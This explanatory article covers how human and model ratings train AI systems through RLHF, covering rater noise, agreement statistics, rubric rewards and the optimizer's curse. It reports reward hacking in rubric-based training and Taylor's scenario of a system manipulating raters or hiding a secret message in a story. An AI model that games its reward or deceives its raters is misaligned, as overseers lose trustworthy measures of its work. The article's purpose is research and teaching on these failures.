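# Human ratings of AI-generated plans and stories, and the limits of detailed human scoring in reinforcement learning

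## From a human rating to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems on tasks that have no answer key. People rate what the system produces, and training adjusts the system so that its later outputs earn higher ratings. Researchers first tried the method mostly on control problems, such as moving simulated robots, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version September 2026), it is now one of several stages in training language models, the systems behind chat assistants. The method depends heavily on the raters. If they can't tell a good output from one that only looks good, training will reward both equally.

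Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the problem with a simple example in a talk at the EA Global conference in 2016. MIRI published the written version in February 2017 as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In the example, a system writes a story, and a person reads it and gives it a score. The score is the system's reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase. Taylor explains in a footnote that in real life the system might be generating plans for curing cancers, with people evaluating how good the plans are. Stories are easier to think about, since everyone has read some and has views on what makes a good one. Overrating a story also does less harm than overrating a cancer plan, which could waste years of laboratory work.

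### Quality and rating

Some notation helps here:

- x is the task, for example "write a story about a lighthouse keeper".
- y is an output, here one particular story.
- U(x, y) is the true quality of y as a response to x, by the standard the designers care about, whether or not anyone can see it.
- B(x, y) is the rating, the score the rater actually gives.

The designers want to increase U, but training has access only to B. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, uses the same letters and explains that for this to make no difference, B must be an "efficient" estimate of U relative to the system. Roughly, this means the system cannot predict where the rating will be too high or too low. This condition is hard to meet because, while choosing y, the system may work through considerations that never occur to the rater, even if the rater is more intelligent.

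To see why predictability matters, write the rating as quality plus an error:

B(x, y) = U(x, y) + e(x, y)

Rater noise is random error, such as when one rater is tired and another is in a good mood. It averages out over many ratings, so the only dependable way to raise B is to raise U. Systematic rater error is shared by raters as a group, such as when they are too generous to stories with a twist ending, and collecting more ratings won't remove it. Suppose a plain story has a true quality of 7 and no error, while a twist story has a true quality of 5 and an error of 3. Their ratings are 7 and 8, so training favours the twist story, and the reward goes up by 1 while the quality goes down by 2. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the error in favour of the worse story is larger than the difference in quality. Training raises U only where the output with the higher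 B also has the higher U.

### How the ratings train the system

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and shifts towards the kinds of action that brought higher rewards. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, explain how the same method applies to a language model. The prompt x is the situation and the whole response y is the action. The model is a "policy", written π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every response it might give to x. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. In practice, the model writes several stories, each story gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable and the others less probable.

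In the stage that usually comes before RLHF, a model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. According to Lambert, RLHF instead works on the response as a whole, and the training signal indicates which response is better without prescribing a particular one. A system can therefore end up writing stories unlike any that a person showed it, which is much of the appeal. But raters will also see outputs that nobody anticipated when writing the rating instructions.

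People can't read every story that training requires, so developers train a second model to predict what the raters would have said. This is the reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the full procedure as three steps, which developers often repeat in a loop:

1. People evaluate a sample of the system's outputs.
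2. Developers fit a reward model that imitates those evaluations.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train the model further on the human evaluations so that its output matches them.

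The reward model's score is an imperfect prediction of the rating B, which is itself an imperfect measure of quality, U. More and better data can bring the prediction closer to B, but even a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would reproduce the raters' shared mistakes. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, one that no improvement within the method can fully remove, because the reward model learns from human approval rather than a ground-truth measure of what is desirable, and a system can exploit the difference.

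Developers partly guard against the prediction error by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the system drifts away from its starting version. Liu and colleagues explain that a system optimised without the penalty may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better at the task. The penalty limits drift towards better stories as much as drift towards overrated ones.

### Scores and comparisons

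A rater can give an absolute score, such as 7 out of 10, as in Taylor's story case, or make a pairwise comparison by picking the better of two stories written for the same prompt. Most reward models learn from comparisons, partly for convenience. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Comparisons also avoid the problem that raters who think equally well of a story may give it different scores.

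Turning a pile of comparisons into scores takes a model of how choices relate to scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Give each output a hidden score, r₁ for y₁ and r₂ for y₂. Then the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, not the rating error above. If the gap r₁ − r₂ is 1, then e⁻¹ is about 0.37 and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose y₁ about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

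Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation. It starts from the raters' comparisons and adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so less probable choices produce a larger loss. If y₁ scores 1 higher than y₂, the loss is about 0.31 when the rater chose y₁ and about 1.31 when the rater chose y₂.

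The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 1 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 101 and 100. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward. A reward model fitted this way has no score that means "good enough". Comparing two dull stories still produces a winner, as does comparing two plans that would both fail.

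The size of the gap reflects how reliably raters prefer one output, which may not match how much better that output is. If raters compare a story that has a glaring spelling mistake in its opening line with a corrected copy, nearly all of them pick the copy, so the gap is large. If they split evenly between a competent story and a brilliant but difficult one, the gap is zero. Training therefore gives more weight to the spelling mistake than to the difference between competence and brilliance.

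### Work with and without a checkable answer

None of this is necessary when a computer can check the answer. A few lines of code can compare the system's answer to a sum with the right one, and developers can run a program it writes against a set of tests. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert lists it as the newest of the main training methods for language models. The reward matches the true quality exactly for a sum but less closely for a program, since code can pass every test and still fail in a case the tests leave out. Even so, how impressive the code looks doesn't affect its test results.

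Lambert uses a pair of poems to illustrate the other case, where there is no right answer to look up. In February 2025 he asked two chat assistants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote competent verses about a fish in a bowl. He contrasts the question of which poem is better with "Who is the president of the United States?", which has a right answer that anyone can look up. To compare the poems, a person reads both and picks the one they prefer.

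Stories are in the same position as the poems. Plans are different, because a plan for curing a cancer has something like an answer, which is whether patients recover when somebody carries it out, but the rater has to score the plan long before then.

For stories and plans alike, the method therefore assumes that the human understands the system's outputs well enough to reward them correctly, as MIRI's version of the talk states directly. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the same institute, argues that being smarter than the system isn't enough to make this safe, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. According to Taylor's talk, a system much smarter than the rater might manipulate the rater into scoring a bad story highly, and a weaker system might still plagiarise a story or hide a secret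 message in one.

This is much more worrying for some tasks than for others. A rater who asks for a short poem about a goldfish can read all of it quickly and will rarely be badly wrong about whether they like it. Taylor was concerned about systems that pursue the rating much more powerfully than any system could in 2016.

### People, model raters and rubrics in current training

Since about 2022, developers have used language models as well as people to rate open-ended work for reward, often by giving the model two answers and a written principle and asking which answer fits the principle better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while data from model raters has low noise and high bias. A model rater is cheap and consistent, but it tends to repeat its mistakes. Lambert advises newcomers to start with model raters and expects larger operations to bring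 people back in later. Some developers already send the difficult examples to people and the rest to a model.

"Low bias" here means lower bias than model raters have, since human raters share errors too. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators who, when asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints, drift towards evasive answers with little content.

The main development of 2025 and 2026 is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a rater, usually a model, scores one at a time before a rule combines the scores into a reward. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Of its ten criteria, five are labeled "hard rule" and five "principle". One hard rule is that the response contains exactly five artifacts, which takes no judgment to check. Another is that the response conveys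 a sense of intrigue and mystery, which is no easier to check than the quality of a story.

Language models commonly write the rubrics as well. Lambert quotes a set of instructions for science questions that has the model read the question and a reference answer, then write 7 to 20 criteria. Most criteria carry a weight from 1 to 5, and common pitfalls carry a small negative weight. A story has no reference answer, so the criteria for a story rubric have to come from somewhere else.

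Developers now mix these sources of reward, sometimes within a single response. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the criteria for each task on images and text into two groups. If a criterion has a checkable answer, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and an ordinary program checks it. A model rater judges the other criteria. Developers can also mix rewards across tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. *Open Rubric System* (2026) returns to pairwise comparison, using a model rater that compares two answers under criteria adapted to the case. According to the paper, scoring each answer separately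 limits how finely the rater can distinguish between answers and leaves more room for gaming the reward.

Criteria that a program can't check still depend on the rater. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained systems on medical and science questions, using one model to score answers against a rubric, then had a separate panel of three stronger models score the results. When the rater was a weak model, the training reward rose a great deal but the panel's scores did not rise with it. A stronger rater made the gap much smaller but did not eliminate it.

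## How finely people can grade open-ended work

"Granular scoring" sometimes means using a rubric to replace one large judgment with many small ones. It can also mean using a scale with more levels, such as a score out of 100 instead of a thumbs up or down. These two methods have different purposes and different limits.

A rating scale with more levels can carry more information. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit, while a score out of ten carries at most about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10). In principle, finer scores let training account for how much better one story is than another, which a single comparison can't show.

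Scoring smaller units is meant to show which parts of a work are good or bad. If a long story gets 4 out of 10, a reader can't tell from the score whether the opening, the dialogue or the ending was weak, and training makes all of the story's word choices less probable. Separate scores for each passage would let training penalize the weak ones, and scores for each criterion would show what kind of fault the story had.

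### How many ratings a small difference takes

Suppose that people score stories out of ten and that rater noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of raters land within 1.5 points of a story's true mean (the average it would get from an unlimited supply of raters). Two stories have true means of 6.0 and 6.3. If n people rate each story, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/n). For a gap of 0.3 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, which is 1.96 standard errors, n has to be

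n = 2 × (1.96 × 1.5 / 0.3)² ≈ 192

That is 192 ratings of each story. Detecting a gap of a whole point takes about 18 ratings, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

Even with 192 ratings of each story, the test detects the difference only about half the time, because random variation pushes the measured gap below the true gap half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 392 ratings per story.

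A finer scale barely helps. Rounding to whole points adds error with a variance of about 0.08, compared with 2.25 for rater noise. Including the rounding error raises the number of ratings needed from 192 to about 199, so switching to a 100-point scale would reduce the number by only about seven. Using just four levels (1, 4, 7 and 10) would raise it to roughly 256. People also tend not to use the whole scale, and *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) describes a well-known tendency to rate most items near the middle.

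In practice nobody collects 192 ratings of one story. A reward model learns from thousands of stories, so noise in the ratings of different twist endings partly cancels out. Rater noise is therefore mostly a matter of paying for enough ratings. But if systematic rater error puts two stories in the wrong order, more ratings only make that order look more certain.

### Measuring agreement between raters

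Researchers usually estimate rater noise by checking how far raters agree, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Three statistics are common:

- Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, p_o, with the rate expected by chance, p_e: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). If two raters choose between pairs of stories and each story is equally likely to be picked, p_e is 0.5. Agreeing on 70% of pairs then gives a kappa of 0.4.
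- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, and it can treat a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.
- The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the stories. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and rater noise has one of 1.5, the ICC of a single rating is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or about 0.31. For the average of three ratings it is about 0.57.

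On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and values around 0 mean that raters agree no more than they would by chance. None of them detects errors that all the raters share, such as overrating twist endings, because those errors don't reduce agreement.

### Crowd workers, experts and ordinary readers

Early research on AI stories relied heavily on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, often through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Problems with their ratings soon appeared. *Plan, Write, and Revise* (2019) collected two ratings per story on a five-point scale and discarded the 11% of pairs that differed by more than two points. *STORIUM* (2020), a paper about a collaborative storytelling platform, reported very low agreement among crowd workers on every property they rated, even fluency. Completion times suggested that most of the workers hadn't read the context.

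In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a person and stories by GPT-2, a weak language model by later standards. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three crowd workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, and English teachers did the same task. The teachers rated the human stories higher than GPT-2's. The crowd workers gave both kinds similar average scores when they saw only one kind at a time.

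In the experiments that used only human-written stories, the crowd workers' ratings were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.09 to 0.27, depending on the criterion and on how strictly the researchers screened the workers. All three workers gave the same score to only 3% to 18% of the stories. When Karpinska and colleagues repeated an identical task on three days with new workers, the same stories averaged 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42 for likability. Many workers also hurried, and dropping those who typically took under 40 seconds per story removed about 42% of the ratings.

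These figures suggest that the noise in the worked example is too low. Likability ratings on the first of those days had a standard deviation of 1.18, or about 2.7 on a ten-point scale, and an alpha of 0.11 implies that little of this came from differences between the stories. If rater noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, distinguishing two stories that differ by 0.3 points takes about 534 ratings of each. In the same paper's survey of 45 earlier studies, the most common number of ratings per item was three.

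Experts do better, but they don't find the task easy. The teachers took longer over GPT-2's stories than over the human ones and agreed less about them. Their preference for human writing seems robust. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) shuffled 200 human stories with 200 by GPT-2 and gave them to three other teachers, who still clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar.

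Crowd workers' poor ratings may not be due to a lack of skill. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, leaves open whether better study design and working conditions would fix the problem. In the experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, crowd workers scored the human stories higher once they saw human and AI stories side by side, so the problem was at least partly that they had nothing to compare against. A newer problem is that crowd workers may not be doing the ratings themselves. *Art or Artifice?* (2023), which used professors, literary agents and other writing specialists as raters, cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers use language models to complete their tasks.

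Careful readers also disagree, and some of their disagreement corresponds to their training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 judgments in which 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared paired excerpts by human writers and AI models. When the models had only been prompted, and not trained further on an author's books, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for writing quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. The general readers preferred the AI excerpts. Kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers, which corresponds to agreeing on about 70% and 54% of pairs if both excerpts were equally likely to win.

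*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses 17 measurable features of the text to model the preferences of each of 101 raters, across 1,471 stories from five existing datasets. The raters fell into two groups. One group, mostly non-experts, gave weight to readability and richness of vocabulary and detail, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how the emotional tone changed.

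So some of what looks like rater noise is a difference in taste. More ratings don't remove it, because the average depends on the mix of raters. A developer who wants stories that the general public enjoys might reasonably treat the experts as the biased group. A developer who wants literary fiction but hires general readers will get a reward that steers the model away from it, and could easily mistake the low kappa among those readers for harmless noise.

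### Does naming the criterion help?

People who disagree about "quality" may still agree about narrower criteria, and researchers have tried to help by defining each level of the scale. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), raters scored stories for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. For engagement, a 3 meant that the story was mildly interesting, and a 5 meant that the rater wished there were a sequel.

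Using those ratings, Chhun and colleagues report ICCs for the average of three raters. The lowest are 0.28 for surprise and 0.29 for coherence, and the highest are 0.48 for relevance and 0.56 for complexity. The mean over the six criteria is 0.40, which corresponds to about 0.18 for a single rater. By the standard formula for pooling raters, reaching 0.8 would take around 18 raters per story.

People don't reliably agree more when they rate narrower aspects of a piece of work. *COKE* (Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues) analysed a dataset in which people rated stories on specific aspects such as the ending or the humour. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was highest for "heartwarming", at 0.37, and lowest for "funny" and "sad", both at 0.17. One person's scores correlated at about 0.30 with other people's scores for the same aspect of the same story.

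Raters agree somewhat more on criteria that describe structure. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) took its criteria from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, who described a plot in five stages: a balanced situation, a disruption, someone recognising the disruption, an attempt to repair it and a new balance. Three raters tagged these stages in 200 very short stories, and the number of stages present determined a score for "narrativity", or how much of a story the text is. The ICC for narrativity was 0.64.

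But agreement on whether a story was logical, which sounds like the most objective of the criteria, was only 0.36. In one case, three raters all read the story carefully but disagreed because they filled a gap in it differently. A man goes to buy a bicycle, finds that he has forgotten his money, and looks for something else he can afford. Two raters gave the story full marks for logic, and one of them explained that the man might still have his everyday cash on him. The third gave it the lowest mark because someone without money can't afford anything.

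### Predicting which story people prefer

A reward model has to predict these judgments, and its accuracy limits what training can learn. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,480 pairs of human stories from the same Reddit forum, with upvotes indicating which story readers preferred. Every pair has a clear difference in votes, and the more popular story is always the later one, so its lead can't come from having had longer to collect votes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best general-purpose model rater, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, and reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%. Accuracy fell to 72% when a reward model was trained to write out its reasoning first.

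The 78% figure measures the reward model's agreement with Reddit votes on stories written by people. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to find the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers who compared the two preferred the one the reward model had rated best only 56.4% of the time. The stories may have been too alike for anyone to separate, or the crowd workers' judgments too noisy. The reward model was also only 47% to 54% accurate on four of the five other writing tests the researchers tried, most of which were built from edited AI drafts. This makes it likelier that part of the problem is bandwagon voting on Reddit.

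*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested raters on a harder task, picking the preferred story out of four, where guessing is right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the most accurate existing rater, at 66.3%. Four of the eight existing reward models did worse than guessing, which requires a consistent preference for the wrong stories. Existing raters did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by AI, so a preference for AI writing probably explains some of their errors. A new reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs reached 75.0%, but training a different starting model on the same data gave only 61.4%.

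Other language models produced many of the test's labels, which people then checked, so the test partly measures agreement between models. The training data also depends on assumptions. One is that a human story is better than an AI rewrite of it, which the researchers checked on 20 examples. Both papers mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

Chhun and colleagues found that language models' ratings matched human ratings very well when averaged over all the stories a system wrote, but only weakly to moderately for individual stories. Someone deciding which of two systems writes better stories can use the averages, but training needs a score for each story. The model raters in that study were also consistent, with ICCs of 0.63 to 0.93 across repeated ratings by the same model, far above the human figures. This shows that their ratings had little noise, but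 not that they were accurate.

### Length, fluency and confidence

Some systematic rater error comes from easily noticed features, of which length is the best documented. In the Reddit data, people preferred the longer story in 65.25% of pairs. Longer stories may deserve some of that advantage, since a writer with more room can do more with a character. But when Fein and colleagues trained a reward model without balancing the data for length, the model amplified the raters' tendency and scored the longer story much higher in most cases.

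Fluency has a similar effect on model raters. In the test by Xia and colleagues, GPT-4o chose correctly 73.3% of the time when the preferred story stood out mainly for its fluency, but only about 63% of the time when it stood out mainly for coherence or creativity. A rater can see fluency on every line but may need to remember an earlier page to notice a flaw in the plot.

A confident tone matters most for factual writing and plans. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive outputs. An unjustified tone of certainty could therefore raise the score of a plan to cure a cancer more than an honest list of things that might go wrong.

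### Smaller units in mathematics and factual answers

The strongest early evidence for splitting a judgment into parts comes from mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on each step of the reasoning. The two gave similar rates of correct answers, but with feedback on steps, fewer solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers alone.

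In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu et al., 2023), raters separately marked irrelevant phrases, false statements and missing information in long factual answers. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. Training on the combined rewards worked better than training on overall preferences.

A step in a calculation is unusually convenient to judge because it either follows from the earlier steps or doesn't, and if every step is valid, so is the conclusion. Factual answers are partly like this. People can check them sentence by sentence, but an answer whose sentences are all true can still mislead by what it leaves out.

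### Rubrics as rewards

Rubric-based training applies the same idea to work with no such steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common form of the reward. For K criteria with weights w₁ to w_K, the rater marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0), and the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Splitting the judgment this way can reduce noise. Say a rater scores nine equally weighted criteria, each with the earlier noise of 1.5. If the nine errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, and detecting a gap of 0.3 takes 22 ratings instead of 192. In practice, the errors are likely to be correlated, because a rater who loves the opening paragraph will probably be generous about everything else. With a correlation of 0.5, the number rises to 107. This precision also applies only to the average of the nine criteria, which may not reflect how good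 the story is.

A rubric's weights can also give the worse story a higher score. Suppose a rubric for the lighthouse story gives 1 point for including a keeper, 2 for a twist, 3 for a character who changes and 4 for events that fit together. A story with everything except events that fit together scores 0.6, while a quiet, consistent story about a keeper, with no twist and no change, scores 0.5. The story that makes no sense therefore ranks higher. Liu, Muston and colleagues avoid this in their measure of overall quality by taking the lowest of three criteria (logical, rational and complete), on the grounds that failing any one of them ruins the story. The drawback is that a story gets no credit for improving on anything except its weakest criterion.

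Rewarding a narrow criterion helped in their experiment. They trained three small language models, with narrativity as the reward, to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after one event in it had changed. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated the results. On the lowest-of-three measure, which runs from 1 to 3, the Llama-based model's score rose from 2.08 to 2.55. A version trained to imitate human endings scored 2.26, and the human endings themselves scored 2.81. Rewarding overall quality directly gave 2.40, but a different model supplied that reward, so the difference may not be due to the criterion alone.

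The only rater, one of the paper's authors, compared stories for 50 prompts without knowing which system had written which, and preferred the narrativity-trained version to the imitation-trained one 72% of the time. Yet the imitation-trained version had scored higher on narrativity in this sample (4.82 against 4.58), often by repeating the original ending whether or not it still made sense. Training on narrativity was useful, but narrativity scores were an unreliable way to judge the resulting stories.

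Mahmoud and colleagues found a clearer failure on their medical questions, even with the stronger of their two training raters. They had a panel of models compare the trained system's answers with those of its starting version. The panel preferred the trained system on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting version on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The models thus rated the trained system's answers as worse even though they met more of the rubric's criteria, but no people took part in this comparison.

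The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting, and less than 9% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. Over training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and they didn't test a rubric with the balance reversed.

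Raters also make mistakes on individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 cases where a training rater marked a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer touched on the right topic without making the required claim. The weaker training rater made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The errors therefore seem to come more from the task of checking criteria than from the quirks of one model.

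Several proposals from 2026 try to fix problems with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* fixes defects in a rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* revises the criteria during training in response to the system's errors, while trying to preserve the original requirements. All of them still combine verdicts on separate criteria.

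### Why good parts need not make a good plot

The weighted sum treats each criterion as if its value didn't depend on the others, but in a plot, the value of a scene depends on the rest of the story. A dull scene in which the keeper oils a hinge may be the most important in the story if the door has to open silently at the end, but a rater who scores that scene alone will mark it down. A thrilling scene can also spoil the rest of the story by making the ending impossible.

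*Retell, Reward, Repeat* gives the example of a story in which Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates and enjoys the museums and shops. In the changed version, her plane crashes into the ocean and everyone on board dies. In the imitation-trained system's continuation, the group was still eager to see the museums and spent hours shopping, and Kimmy was very excited. Each sentence is clear and grammatical, and would pass if a rater saw it alone. The model rater gave the story full marks for completeness and the lowest possible marks for being logical and rational.

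A contradiction is easy to spot in a five-sentence story. In a longer story, a rater can approve each of 20 scenes and still have 190 pairs of scenes to check against each other, plus any groups of three or more. Adding a rubric item such as "the events are consistent" doesn't reduce this work, because the rater has to make all of these comparisons to score it. That requires reading the whole story, which gets harder as stories get longer. *STORIUM* couldn't show its crowd workers the full story so far because it was too long for the task.

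## What happens when a system is selected for high ratings

Ratings can be accurate on average and still be far too high for the top-rated output. The story with the highest rating in a large pool is usually there partly because it is good and partly because the rater overrated it. Stories that the rater underrated rarely come first, so among the winners, underrating no longer cancels out overrating.

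*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.04.

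The curse weakens when the options differ in value, because the best one is then chosen more often for its true value, but it weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one unit apart, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

### Choosing the best-rated of 1,000 stories

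Suppose a system writes 1,000 stories and a rater scores them all. Each rating B is the story's true quality U plus an error e. U and e are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so B has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated story has an expected rating of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

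The expected true quality of a story with rating b is

E[U | B = b] = b × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)) = b / 2

The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points are error. Choosing by rating still helps, since stories picked at random would average 0. A perfect rater would have picked a story with a quality of about 3.24.

Smith and Winkler propose discounting each estimate in this way, using Bayesian statistics. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a separate 2007 paper that took much the same approach. If all the ratings are equally noisy, discounting corrects the expected quality of the top story but doesn't change which story ranks first. It can change which story ranks first when some ratings are more reliable than others. For example, a rating of 4 from one rater becomes 2, while an average rating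 of 3 from nine independent raters becomes 2.7, because their average has only a ninth of the error variance.

Having more raters leads to a better choice of story and brings the winner's rating closer to its quality. If nine raters score every story, the winner's expected rating is 3.4 and its expected quality is 3.1. With 100 raters, the two numbers differ by only 0.03. These gains depend on the raters' errors being independent. If half of the error variance is shared, the winner has an expected rating of 4.0 and an expected quality of 2.6, even with an unlimited number of raters.

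### Rare outputs that fool every rater

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 gets a 6 from every rater, although its true quality is −3. It might be a polished plan for curing a cancer, but with a fatal flaw outside the raters' expertise. Such outputs barely affect the average accuracy of the ratings, because a 9-point error on one output in 1,000 adds 0.009 points to the average error.

A pool of n candidates contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 candidates and 63% for 1,000. When one is present, it nearly always gets the highest rating, because the best of 1,000 ordinary outputs has only about a 1% chance of being rated above 6.

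| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains a fooling output | Winner's average rating | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5 | −1.0 |

Average true quality peaks at about 1.4 with roughly 60 candidates, then falls while the rating keeps rising. With 1,000 candidates, choosing the best-rated output is worse than choosing at random.

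More raters don't help much here, because they all give the fooling output a 6. Even with unlimited raters and no noise, the average quality of the best-rated of 1,000 outputs only improves from −1.0 to −0.7, and the chance of a fooling output in the pool is still 63%. Halving the ratings to discount for noise doesn't help either, because the fooling output's 6 becomes a 3, which is still higher than a typical ordinary winner's halved rating of 2.3.

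Tests with few candidates are also unlikely to reveal the problem. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N answers and a reward model picks one. They prove that if a defect is confined to the top fraction δ of the ratings, it can change the average quality of the winner by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the full range of quality. The defect therefore has little effect on average quality until N approaches 1/δ. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of ratings about half the time, so a reward model's average accuracy over all outputs may be a poor guide to how well it picks winners.

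Reinforcement learning has no explicit pool of candidates, but it can reach the same result by shifting probability towards highly rewarded outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
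| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the starting probabilities, average acceptability is 0.74 and the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88, so the reward model would look excellent in a test. Moderate training, with a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the starting version, mostly moves probability from output 2 to output 1 and can raise average acceptability to about 0.86. After training with no penalty, the system eventually produces only output 3, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

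### Goodhart's law

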